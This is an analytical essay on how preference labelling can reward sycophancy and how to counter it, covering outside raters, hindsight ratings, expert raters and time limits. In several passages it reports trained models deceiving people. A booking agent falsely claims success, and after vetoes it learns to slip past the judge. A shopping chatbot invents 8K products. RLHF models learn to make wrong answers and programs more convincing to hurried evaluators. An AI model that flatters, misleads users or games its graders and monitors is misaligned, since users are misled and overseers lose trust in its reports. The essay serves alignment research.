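Having outside annotators rate responses may do little to stop labels from rewarding sycophancy if the instructions tell the annotators to think like the user. That instruction makes sense when the aim is to predict user satisfaction. Chu, Ai and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search*, asked their outside annotators to take the user's role as far as possible.

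The Reddit experiment suggests that asking raters to take the user's perspective could bring approval bias back. Its participants had no stake in the dispute but imagined being the poster, and they preferred the supportive response by the same 9% as people discussing their own conflicts. The two experiments used different conversations, and neither included a group of detached readers, so they don't show that taking the user's perspective caused the preference. Still, it seems safer to ask raters whether a response is correct and would serve the user well than to ask how they would feel if they received it.

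A more drastic option is to hide the user's opinion from the rater. For example, "I think muscle turns into fat without exercise, is that right?" would become "Does muscle turn into fat without exercise?" Someone also has to edit the responses, because an opening like "You're basically right" reveals the user's opinion. For feedback on a piece of writing, the editor would remove any statement that the user wrote it or likes it. Sharma and colleagues found that assistants gave more positive feedback on the same text when the user made such a statement. A rater who can't see the statement has to judge whether the text deserves the praise.

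A rater who can't see the user's opinion can't tell whether a correction was tactful, or whether it dealt with what had confused this particular user. A developer who cares about these things would need a second label from someone who sees the whole conversation. Hiding the opinion also doesn't correct the rater's own mistakes, so a rater who believes that muscle turns into fat will still choose the wrong response.

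The workers in the misconception experiment saw the user's claim, so they can't be compared with workers who didn't. The nearest evidence concerns a reward model. Before each conversation, Sharma and colleagues inserted a passage in which the user asks for an assessment of the facts regardless of the user's own beliefs. With this passage added, the same reward model selected less sycophantic responses. People may not react in the same way, but telling raters that the user wants to know if the claim is wrong would take almost no effort.

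### Letting outsiders veto user votes

Developers have good reasons to want user votes. They are plentiful and nearly free, and Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, argue that users are the best judges of responses to their own questions. The drawback that concerns them is carelessness. Their solution is to show each user responses from a stronger and a weaker model, and to model the user's choices as

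$$P(\text{user } j \text{ prefers the stronger model}) = \frac{1}{2} + \eta_j\left(\mu - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

Here $\mu$ is how often a fully attentive user would prefer the stronger model, and $\eta_j$ is user $j$'s attentiveness, from 0 to 1. If $\mu$ is 70%, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model 70% of the time, and someone clicking at random picks it half the time. The developer estimates $\eta_j$ from each user's history and keeps the labels of attentive users.

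This filters out random clicking, but it would keep the labels of a user who reliably prefers flattery. If the stronger model is also the more sycophantic one, as it was in the OLMo 3 training data, that user would appear especially attentive. The remaining labels could then be more biased than the original ones.

A veto deals with the bias more directly, by having an outside judge review the responses that users approved of and discard the bad ones. The judge doesn't have to be very accurate to improve the average. Suppose users choose the agreeing response in 60 of 100 mixed pairs, and the judge mistakenly discards 5% of the correct votes. The agreement win rate would still fall below 50% if the judge discarded 37% of the wrong votes.

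But the judge will mostly catch the obvious cases. Suppose half of the 100 pairs contain a clumsy agreeing response and half a persuasive one, and the judge discards 90% of the wrong votes on the clumsy half but only 10% on the persuasive half.

| Pairs | Agreement win rate before the veto | Agreement win rate after the veto |
|---|---|---|
| Clumsy agreeing response | 60% | 14% |
| Persuasive agreeing response | 60% | 59% |
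| All pairs | 60% | 44% |

The overall rate looks like a success. But strong optimisation favours persuasive agreement, and there the labels have hardly changed.

Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to veto conversations during training. They tried a general question about harm, a written set of principles, a five-point scale with a strict cut-off, and a version that turned vetoed responses into negative examples. Vetoes often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly the best.

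In one task, a booking failed because of an error the user couldn't see. Without vetoes, the model learned to claim the booking had succeeded. With vetoes, it stopped lying and learned to talk the user out of the trip, which is harder to recognise as misconduct. In the therapy and political conversations, the judge identified most of the harmful responses, but the model still learned to behave harmfully from the borderline cases the judge let through.

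These vetoes came from a small model, and better graders now exist. A stronger judge would presumably let fewer bad cases through, and a human judge might too. But the simulated booking agent learned a tactic that its judge didn't veto, so a developer who uses vetoes should keep checking samples of the approved conversations by hand and shouldn't treat a falling veto rate as proof that the model is improving.

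### Asking the user later

Another possibility is to keep the user as the rater but wait until they know how things turned out. OpenAI's first account of the GPT-4o episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, give a theoretical reason to expect delayed ratings to be better. Let $z$ be the user's state of mind after the conversation, $s$ the true state of the world, and $U(s, z)$ the benefit that the user can expect from acting on what they now believe. An immediate rating reflects

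$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\left[U(s, z)\right]$$

where $b$ is the user's belief about the world. The model can raise this number by making the user too optimistic. A later rating reflects

$$V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}\left[U(s, z)\right]$$

where $P$ describes the world independently of anything the model said. The response can now improve the rating only by leading the user to a better decision.

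Waiting for real outcomes is slow and may harm people, so Liang and colleagues simulated the outcomes instead. In their main task, a chatbot that can see every product feature helps a customer, who has to ask about them, choose among three products. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, worked out whether the purchase met the customer's needs, and chose the better of two interactions. The researchers trained one chatbot on choices made before the outcome was known and another on choices made afterwards. When no product had the 8K resolution the customer wanted, the first chatbot claimed that two of them did, while the second said that none did.

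The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with one chatbot or the other. In the table below, utility is −1 if the shopper bought a product that didn't meet their requirement, 0 if they bought nothing, and positive if they bought a suitable product, reaching 1 if they paid the lowest available price.

| Feedback used in training | Immediate rating (out of 5) | Rating after the outcome | Utility | Regret rate |
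|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Simulated hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The immediate ratings are almost identical, so a developer who collected only those would have no reason to prefer the honest chatbot. The later ratings differ clearly. This is good evidence that the timing of a rating matters, but less direct evidence about human labels, because people tested the finished chatbots while a language model supplied the training labels. The effect on sycophancy outside shopping was also small. On a separate benchmark where lower is better, the original model scored 0.685, the one trained on immediate feedback 0.700, and the one trained on hindsight 0.667.

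A delayed rating, unlike a change of rater, can correct a detection error, because by then the user has found out that the television isn't 8K. But it works only when the outcome arrives soon and is clearly related to the advice. A person who wrongly believes that muscle turns into fat may never discover the mistake.

Personal disputes raise a further problem, because sycophantic advice can change how the user interprets what happens next. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* reports a live experiment in which people who had talked to a sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right, and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship, than people who had talked to a critical one. Someone who doesn't apologise and then loses a friend may blame the friend and still rate the advice highly months later.

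A simulated outcome can avoid this if the simulator doesn't see the conversation. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulator then gives the chatbot no incentive to mislead, because nothing it tells the user can change the simulated facts. Such a simulation is easy to set up for a product with a list of features but much harder for a quarrel, where the simulator would have to invent the other person's reaction.

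### What outsiders can't judge

Users know things about their own conversations that outsiders don't, and several studies have measured how much is lost when outsiders do the rating. Svikhnushina and Pu (2024), in *Online vs Offline*, asked crowd workers to rate transcripts of conversations between people and four chatbots designed to show empathy. The workers barely agreed with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, ranged from 0.05 for politeness to 0.11 for overall quality.

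The workers' ratings of individual conversations also correlated only weakly (0.32) with those of the people who had chatted. When the ratings were averaged over many conversations, the correlation rose to 0.97, although agreement on rankings was weaker, at 0.61. Outsiders may therefore be adequate for comparing whole systems but unreliable for judging a single conversation, as a preference label requires. The chatbots were much more primitive than current ones, but it isn't obvious that better writing would make warmth or politeness easier to agree on.

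GPT-4 matched the users' ratings better than the human outsiders did, with a rank correlation of 0.58 against 0.32. Svikhnushina and Pu treat this as an advantage, which is reasonable if the aim is to predict satisfaction. It is less clearly an advantage if the aim is to reduce sycophancy, because user ratings include the preference for agreement that third-party rating is supposed to remove, and a grader that closely matches those ratings may reproduce that preference.

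Disagreement among outside raters is a problem whichever standard they use. Random labels pull the agreement win rate towards 50%. If careful labels would favour agreement 35% of the time and 40% of the labels are effectively random, the measured rate is 0.6 × 35% + 0.4 × 50%, or 41%. This noise can't by itself make the labels reward sycophancy, but it reduces the margin that protects against errors in the reward model.

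Discussion can bring raters into agreement. Chu and colleagues had nine annotators, in groups of three, rate conversations in which human assistants answered people's questions. When the annotators first rated whole conversations on a five-point scale, they agreed slightly less than chance would predict, with a Fleiss' kappa (a measure similar to alpha) of −0.13. Kappa rose to 0.40 after two rounds of private revision and to 0.96 after the annotators met to talk. But raters can agree and still be wrong. When the initial ratings split two to one on whether the user was satisfied, the user agreed with the lone annotator in 36% of conversations.

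In the discussions, annotators also moved towards a lone dissenter's rating more readily when it was the lower one. Chu and colleagues suggest that the dissenter had often noticed a specific fault. If the same holds for mixed pairs, a single objection to an agreeable response is a good reason to review that response, but a simple majority vote would discard that objection.

Some of the disagreement between users and outside raters comes from users' own inconsistency. In a seven-conversation pilot for *AttuneBench* (2026), a benchmark for emotional intelligence, one annotator tried to predict which responses users had preferred. The annotator was right 64% of the time on six conversations. On the seventh, which was the annotator's own from some weeks earlier, they matched their original choices 60% of the time. One person and one conversation are weak evidence, but they give some reason not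 to treat a user's label as a fixed truth that outsiders miss.

The losses are probably greatest where a good answer depends on who is asking. In a small test in *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), human judges agreed on 94% of comparisons for ordinary prompts but only 40% for prompts tailored to a particular user. The tailored prompts often had longer responses and more requirements, and the judges didn't necessarily share the user's preferences. Outsiders also misread feelings. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared people's labels for the emotions in their own posts with other readers' labels and found kappas between 0 and 0.45. A rater who can't tell whether a user is distressed or merely annoyed will struggle to judge whether a comforting reply was kind or evasive.

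Developers could recover some of this information by asking users what they need before showing them any response, then passing that description to the outside rater. Users would then supply the goal without rating the response. Developers could also split the questions, asking users whether a response addressed their problem and outside raters whether it was correct. Neither arrangement seems to have been tested against sycophancy, but both could easily be included in a paired experiment comparing two labelling processes.

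Third-party rating also means strangers read private conversations. The most worrying cases are often the most personal, and OpenAI says people now use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than they did even a year before the GPT-4o episode. It also reports that a model's memory of earlier chats can sometimes make sycophancy worse. A rater may need to read those chats too to recognise this, and removing identifying details could remove the evidence. Developers can instead pay people to share their conversations or write realistic ones, but people in serious trouble are probably the least likely to volunteer.

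## Using domain experts as raters

Suppose someone who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, tells a chatbot that ibuprofen must be safe for their back pain because shops sell it without a prescription. The chatbot agrees and adds sensible advice about the dose and taking it with food. A rater with no medical training may see nothing wrong, but a pharmacist would notice that the response omits the risk of serious bleeding from taking the two drugs together.

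Domain experts recognise more false statements than lay people do and know which omissions matter, but only within their own subject, so a pharmacist is no better than a lay person at rating answers about tenancy law.

### How much better detection can achieve

Let $d$ be the probability that a rater misses the error in an agreeing response. Let $m$ be the probability that they choose this response if they miss the error, and $a$ the probability that they choose it even though they have seen the error. The agreement win rate is then

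$$w = d\,m + (1 - d)\,a$$

Hiring experts lowers $d$, but even if $d$ fell to zero, the win rate would still be $a$, which measures approval bias. In the invented example below, $m$ is 75%, lay raters miss 40% of errors, and experts miss 10%.

| Raters who see the error but choose agreement anyway | Win rate with lay raters | Win rate with experts |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (perhaps a factual question) | 42% | 26% |
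| 50% (perhaps a personal dispute) | 60% | 53% |

In the second row, experts improve the labels but leave the win rate above 50%, so training would still make the model more sycophantic. No published study seems to have measured $a$ for experts, and the available research is mostly about $d$.

### Lay and expert raters on emotional support

The most relevant comparison of lay and expert raters is *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026). The study had GPT-5.6 Luna respond to 30 Reddit posts by people venting or asking for advice, three times each: with no special instructions, as a close friend, and as a therapist. Ninety-four American adults each read one post and rated its three responses, so each response received about three lay ratings. Two clinically trained raters, recruited from a university counselling programme, separately coded 60 of the 90 responses.

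Both groups marked whether each response showed any of nine behaviours. Three of these counted as endorsing the user's framing: agreeing with the user about who was to blame, stating the user's guesses about other people's motives or the future as fact, and intensifying the emotion. For example, telling a user that their friend clearly doesn't respect them would count, because the model has heard only one side.

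With three behaviours and 60 responses, there were 180 possible instances of endorsement, and both experts marked 30 as present. By majority vote, the lay raters caught 18 of those 30 (60%, 95% confidence interval 42% to 75%). Where both experts marked the behaviour absent, the lay majority agreed 86% of the time. Lay raters were much better at noticing comfort, catching 86% of the instances that both experts marked.

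Suppose lay raters make 1,000 such judgements at these rates, and 300 of the items contain endorsement. They catch 180 of these, miss 120, and wrongly flag 98 of the other 700. If the developer discards everything they flag, 722 items remain and 17% of those contain endorsement, down from 30%. Given the confidence interval, the number of missed cases could plausibly be anywhere from 75 to 174.

These raters were explicitly told to look for endorsement, unlike people giving ordinary preference labels. Their overall ratings were even less informative. On a scale from 0 to 4, they gave the friend's responses 2.87 for helpfulness and the therapist's 2.78. Yet in a larger set of about 8,900 responses coded by AI graders, the friend stated the user's assumptions as fact 13 percentage points more often than the therapist and agreed with the user's moral judgements 7 points more often. Lay people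 therefore didn't penalise the extra endorsement, though they didn't clearly reward it.

The study is weaker evidence for hiring experts than the 60% figure makes it seem. The two experts agreed only moderately on endorsement, with a kappa of 0.40 and an interval from 0.04 to 0.64. Chi and colleagues left the cases the experts disagreed on out of the detection rates, so the lay raters missed 40% of the clearest cases. But the study has no comparable figure for a single expert, because it used the two experts' shared judgment as the right answer.

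Some of the disagreement may come from the rubric. Raters score a behaviour from 1 to 4 once they have marked it as present, but for stating assumptions as fact, a score of 1 means no endorsement. Endorsement also isn't always a mistake, since some users really have been treated badly. The experts only coded behaviours and didn't choose between responses, so the study doesn't show whether they would have preferred the less endorsing ones.

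### Why more lay votes may not help

Collecting more lay votes might be cheaper than hiring an expert, but whether it works depends on why lay raters miss things. For example, two imaginary populations of raters could both produce a 60% detection rate with three votes. In one, every rater has a 57% chance of noticing any given case. In the other, 59% of cases are obvious and 90% of raters notice them, while the rest are subtle and only 15% of raters notice them.

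| Votes per item | Every case equally hard | Some cases obvious, others subtle |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60% | 60% |
| 11 | 68% | 59% |
| 101 | 91% | 59% |

Extra votes cancel out random slips, but they can't recover the subtle cases that most raters miss.

The lay raters in the emotional-support study barely agreed with one another about endorsement (their intraclass correlation was 0.08, where 1 is perfect agreement). This suggests a lot of random error, which more votes would reduce. But *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) found errors that crowdworkers shared. It compared three communication experts with crowdworkers on 200 conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. The crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of 21 questions.

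In one set of conversations, the experts considered some cases dismissive of the other person's feelings. In 48% of these, at least one crowdworker thought the supporter had validated those feelings or shown understanding. No two experts disagreed in that way. Averaging the crowdworkers' ratings did not bring them up to the experts' level of agreement, and neither did giving the workers who rated another set an hour of training.

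However, on six of the nine questions with ratings from the people who had sought support, the crowdworkers came closer to those ratings than the experts did. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the support seekers and the crowdworkers may both simply have been generous. If so, the closer match is no reason to trust crowdworkers to detect empty reassurance.

### Confident wrong answers

In fields with firmer facts, lay raters struggle mainly because wrong answers can sound authoritative. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed several language models to write either assertively or cautiously. Crowdworkers marked errors in the responses, and the researchers carefully labelled a subset themselves for comparison. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and more of them in assertive responses. They also reported more factual errors in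 cautious responses than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious ones.

The models are long out of date, but the bias was in the readers and could easily affect mixed pairs, in which a careful correction may contain more qualifications than the response that agrees. However, the study isn't clear evidence that expertise helps, because the "experts" were the researchers, who weren't specialists in every topic and may simply have taken more care.

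In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), four physicians judged the accuracy of GPT-3's answers to patients' questions. About 100 lay people then read some of these answers, along with answers by doctors, without knowing who had written them. They called 95% of the high-accuracy GPT-3 answers valid and 87% of the low-accuracy ones, and that eight-point gap is a weak signal to train on. They called only 81% of the doctors' answers valid, perhaps because those were harder to understand. The low-accuracy group included answers that most of the physicians had marked only as "maybe" accurate, so 87% is not the rate at which people believe outright falsehoods.

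A small study of newer models, *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026), supports the same conclusion. Five physicians and ten lay people rated answers by ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 30 medical questions from Reddit. The physicians' ratings differed clearly between models on accuracy, completeness and potential harm, while the lay ratings were about equally favourable for all three. However, the lay people rated different qualities, such as trustworthiness and ease of understanding. They tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians rated them as more accurate and complete. An expert may therefore prefer an answer that the user can't follow, which is a reason to ask about clarity separately.

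There is less evidence on programming. Hosking and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Kabir and colleagues in which people preferred ChatGPT's answers to human ones 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. Neither that study nor any published study of mathematicians seems to directly compare experts with lay raters on sycophantic answers.

### Lawyers comparing drafts

Experts don't always choose reliably, even in their own field. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,530 comparisons from 51 practising lawyers with a median of ten years' experience. The lawyers compared drafts for 30 realistic legal tasks, such as analysing a court order or revising a contract clause. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the drafts and was instructed to make each one excellent, good or intermediate.

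The lawyers chose the draft with the higher intended quality 66.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In 66.2% of cases, a lawyer's choice matched the majority view of the other lawyers who compared the same two quality levels on the same task, though they had usually seen different versions of the drafts.

The better drafts also tended to be longer. The researchers rewrote some of the weaker drafts to be longer than the better ones and collected 300 more comparisons. They estimated that length accounted for about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over chance. Removing that share across the whole dataset would leave the better draft with a win rate of roughly 56%. Length isn't necessarily a bias here, since good legal work often covers more exceptions, but a lay reader can also see which draft is longer.

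Yang and colleagues included no lay raters, so their results don't show how much a law degree helps. The drafts differed in general quality rather than in whether they accepted a client's false claim, so a lawyer might well spot a plain legal error far more often than 67% of the time. The study is better evidence that overall preferences have limits even when experts give them, though these experts usually spent only a couple of minutes on each judgment.

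### Matching and screening experts

Experts need to know about the particular item they are rating, and a credential doesn't reliably show that they do. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) tested whether people could tell if "they" referred to one person or several. Crowdworkers who said they were experts in English language got 68.5% right, and those who didn't got 69.0%. Students recruited locally for their knowledge of English got 80.8%, even though it was their second language. The paper suggests that the recruitment platform described the expertise too vaguely for crowdworkers to know whether they had it.

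An expert with a real credential may still not know a question's specific topic well enough to judge answers to it. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) had experts, mostly computer scientists, assess long AI-written reports. Some reports answered questions close to the experts' field, and others answered questions the experts had written about topics they knew intimately. The experts then saw cases where an AI grader disagreed with them about which passages were relevant. They adopted the grader's answer more often when the question was near the edge of their expertise, and more often treated the difference as a matter of opinion when the topic was their own. The study had only five experts and 45 questions in all, so this is suggestive at best.

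A developer can borrow the matching method, in which experts mark each question as within, near or outside their expertise and receive the closest matches first. Hwang and colleagues also recommend having experts write their own questions when a task needs deep knowledge. But experts who judge responses to their own questions may favour those that confirm their views, which would reward sycophancy. It would be safer to have one specialist write the question and another judge the responses.

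The next step is to screen the experts with planted pairs whose answers are already settled. Suppose the test has 20 mixed pairs and the pass mark is 17. A rater who is right 90% of the time has an 87% chance of passing, and one who is right 65% of the time has only a 4% chance. But a rater who is right 80% of the time still has a 41% chance, so the developer should keep planting pairs after the raters have started work.

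As in any test with mixed pairs, the responses that agree with the user should be persuasive, and the test should include control pairs in which the user is right.

### Asking for reasons

Expert raters should say what is wrong with the response they reject, preferably by quoting the sentence or naming the missing fact, so that a second expert can check the objection. These explanations also help separate approval bias from detection errors, since an expert who writes that two drugs interact but still chooses the reassuring response has seen the problem.

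An expert's reasons matter partly because they can lead the expert to abandon a correct answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians working in dermatology answer multiple-choice questions, then read an AI system's answer with its sources. In 48 cases, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. Physicians abandoned their correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought at least one source supported the AI's answer, and in 2 of the 25 where they thought none did.

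The numbers are small, and the sources may have looked most convincing on the hardest questions. Still, a sycophantic response with plausible citations could mislead a specialist. These physicians had recorded their own answers before seeing the AI's, so writing an answer down first doesn't prevent the problem, but it lets the developer find the cases where an expert switched answers and send those cases to someone else.

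Knowing who wrote a response can also influence experts' ratings. In the study by Shekar and colleagues, physicians who knew which answers came from an AI rated those answers as less accurate than the doctors' answers, while a separate group who didn't know saw no significant difference. Preference labels usually compare two AI responses, but hiding which model wrote each is still an easy precaution.

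### When experts disagree

Two qualified people should independently label at least a sample of the items, and someone should then work out the reason for any disagreements. A third expert can settle a factual dispute by checking the evidence, but this may not settle a dispute about what good practice requires.

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 AI responses to invented mental health messages. They used a shared rubric, yet their intraclass correlations ranged from only 0.087 to 0.295. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a bad label could do the most damage. On some measures, two psychiatrists' average ratings differed by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale.

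Interviews suggested that the three psychiatrists disagreed because they had different priorities, not because they were careless. One put safety first, another cared most about keeping the person engaged, and the third gave more weight to cultural context. Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging such ratings produces a compromise that may not correspond to any coherent approach to treatment. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) similarly treats expert disagreement as something to study rather than noise to remove.

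A majority vote doesn't solve this either. Suppose 60% of the available psychiatrists favour one approach. A majority of five chosen at random would favour it 68% of the time, so the label would mostly reflect which approach was more common among the people hired.

But low agreement isn't inevitable in mental health. *VERA-MH* (2026) reports chance-corrected agreement of 0.77 between practising clinicians who rated simulated conversations for safety. The psychiatrists also had a calibrated rubric, so a rubric alone can't explain the difference. *VERA-MH* had narrowed its rubric's questions and arranged them in a fixed sequence, which may have helped.

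The experts in the study by Kumar and colleagues also agreed more on specific behaviours. Their median kappa was 0.69 on whether a supporter had encouraged the other person to say more, but 0.43 on whether the supporter had demonstrated understanding. For sycophancy, asking whether a response states the user's guess as fact is probably better than asking whether it is good therapy. Once clinicians have helped write such questions, other people may be able to answer them. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) reports substantial agreement among raters on criteria for responding to people with psychosis, and leaves the use of domain experts as raters to future work.

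If experts still disagree after comparing reasons, the developer can leave the pair out of the preference data or keep both labels with the reasons. Forcing a single label would teach the reward model that one school of thought is correct.

### When the model knows more than the expert

An expert can also be wrong where the model is right. The physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues answered 70.8% of questions correctly without help. On a larger sample from the same question bank, five language models scored between 76.9% and 92.7% without looking anything up. The two sets of questions weren't identical, but the gap between the physicians and the best model, GPT-5, is large.

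Suppose an expert and a model have accuracies of 70.8% and 92.7% on the same questions, and their errors are independent. Only the expert would be right on about 5% of the questions, and only the model on about 27%. The model would therefore be right in about five of every six cases where exactly one of them is. Always letting the expert overrule the model would add errors to the labels.

Experts can compare two responses more easily than they can answer from memory, because a response that corrects the user may explain something the expert had forgotten. Even so, if an expert rejects a correction that several strong models support, the developer should check the evidence before accepting the label.

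Disagreement between models can also show where expert time is most useful. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) applies this idea to annotation guidelines. It ranks categories by how much models disagree about them and gives experts the most disputed ones. In one version, the experts supply reasons as well as labels. The same approach could select mixed pairs for expert review, but it would miss any misconception that all the models share. Experts should therefore also see a random sample of the pairs on which the models agree.

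### From expert labels to a trained model

No published study seems to have trained a model on expert labels and then measured its sycophancy. Yang and colleagues say they don't attempt a training comparison, and the studies of physicians and counsellors report only ratings. The case for experts therefore depends on the assumption that better detection will improve the reward model and, in turn, the model's behaviour.

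Expert labels may not remove the preference for agreement if experts label only a small part of the data. Suppose the agreement win rate is 55% in lay labels and 30% in expert labels. If experts label a random tenth of the mixed pairs, the overall rate is 52.5%, which still favours agreement. They would have to label more than a fifth to bring the rate below 50%. Experts could label fewer pairs if they concentrated on the subjects where lay raters do worst, provided that the reward model learns to treat those subjects differently.

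In a direct test, experts and lay people would label the same pairs, and researchers would train one copy of a model on each set of labels and compare how often each copy accepts false claims. The test questions should include subjects outside the experts' field. If the expert-trained copy is better only within that field, a developer would need specialists for every subject in which sycophancy matters.

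## Giving raters more time per item

Even a qualified rater can miss an error for lack of time. Suppose a user attaches a 4,000-word tenancy agreement and says it lets them leave with a month's notice. One response agrees, and the other points to a clause that requires three months. Anyone who finds the clause can choose correctly, but a rater with two minutes will probably pick the response that sounds better informed.

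Extra time does little for a rater who doesn't know whether muscle turns into fat, because there is no document to check.

### Three minutes for a fifteen-minute passage

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence on hurried raters. In one task, a small language model answered two-choice questions about long stories and articles from the QuALITY dataset and wrote an argument for each choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, then had three minutes with the passage and the argument to decide which answer was right. In a second task, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases.

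*QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) reports that the average passage has 5,159 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). That is about 3,900 words, or roughly 15 minutes of reading at 250 words a minute. At that speed, evaluators with three minutes could read at most a fifth of the passage, so they had to rely heavily on the model's argument.

The researchers compared evaluations of the model's output before and after preference training. The last column covers only the questions that both versions got wrong.

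| Task and source of the reward | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs after training, although the outputs were barely more accurate.

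Lack of effort doesn't explain the evaluators' mistakes. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after the model was trained. On programs, they spent slightly longer after the training (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, yet made more mistakes. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

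But the study doesn't show how much people would have improved with more time, because everyone had a time limit. It also doesn't test sycophancy directly, since the model defended its own answer rather than a user's belief. It is still relevant because persuasive defences of wrong answers also make mixed pairs difficult.

### What the untimed judges could see

One detail of the study seems to count against giving raters more time. Wen and colleagues trained the reward model for the reading task on judgements people had made without a time limit, and training a language model with this reward model still made wrong answers more convincing.

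Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) collected those judgements for *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, and they kept the story from their judges. The judges saw the question, two possible answers and up to 900 words of argument, with a marker on each quotation that really appeared in the story. They could think for as long as they liked. The result is therefore weak evidence about raters who have both the time and the source.

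The reward model had even less information, because it received only the question, the answers and a single argument. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) point out that it therefore couldn't distinguish true answers from false ones. They also found that the code cut the stories so short that the language model lacked the necessary information in about 86–88% of examples. When they gave both models the full story and switched to a newer language model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did this for only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human study.

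In a reply published with *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique, the original team explains that it withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate raters who have no time to check a long text. That fairly describes some labelling, but a reward model with no access to the source represents a rater who never opens it, which is more extreme than one who has three minutes. The error rates are still good evidence that these outputs fooled hurried people, but weaker evidence that ordinary preference training produces them.

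Suppose raters carefully check 100 tenancy agreements, and "one month's notice" is the right answer for half of them. If the reward model receives the responses but not the agreements, it has no way to tell when that answer is right, and it can only learn from features such as tone. A developer who pays for time to check documents must therefore give the reward model the same documents.

### How much time alone can achieve

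In a more direct comparison from the original QuALITY project, Pang and colleagues had people from a pool of 45 recruited annotators answer four-option questions with and without a time limit. With 45 seconds per question, including 40 seconds to skim or search the passage, they got 48.2% right. With no limit, their answers matched the final answer key 91.2% of the time.

The answer key partly reflected the untimed annotators' own answers, which inflates the second figure. But three new annotators per question, who had not helped set the key, reached 93.5% by majority vote, so time clearly matters when the rater has the answer in front of them.

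With the same 45 seconds, annotators' accuracy also rose with practice, from 39.5% in the first round to 58.4% in the last, probably because they learned better ways to search the text.

The untimed condition also took less time than its name suggests. Annotators spent 50–60 minutes on a passage, but they answered 20 questions about it, along with three short questions about the quality of each. That is about three minutes per question, the same as the limit that Wen and colleagues set. The annotators did much better than those evaluators, though they also had no misleading argument to resist. Developers can save time in the same way by giving one rater several comparisons that depend on the same document.

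No published experiment seems to have varied the time raters have to label preferences and measured the effect on sycophancy. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) reports a related experiment, in which participants with sufficient time were better at judging the relevance, trustworthiness and stance of information. The effect was modest. The published statistics imply that time explains about 6% of the variation in overall scores that remains after accounting for the other factors. Even with sufficient time and no chatbot to help, participants averaged only 44% on trustworthiness.

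### When thinking longer makes things worse

Psychologists often use a drift-diffusion model to relate decision time to accuracy. In this model, a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold for one option or the other. Let $\mu$ be the average rate at which the evidence favours the right answer, and let $a$ be the threshold, which is higher for a more cautious person. With the noise set to a standard level,

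$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2a\mu}}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{time}] = \frac{a}{\mu}\tanh(a\mu)$$

The table gives accuracy and average time for three invented items. The units of time are arbitrary.

| Item | Less cautious rater ($a = 1$) | More cautious rater ($a = 2$) |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious error ($\mu = 1$) | 88%, time 0.8 | 98%, time 1.9 |
| Subtle error ($\mu = 0.5$) | 73%, time 0.9 | 88%, time 3.0 |
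| Misleading evidence ($\mu = -0.5$) | 27%, time 0.9 | 12%, time 3.0 |

In the last row, the rater's evidence favours the wrong response, perhaps because they share the user's misconception or find the agreeing response persuasive. Thinking for longer makes them more likely to choose that response. Finding the relevant clause in the tenancy agreement would help because it changes the evidence. The model is a simplification, especially for judgements that take minutes, but it shows why time to think and time to check can have opposite effects.

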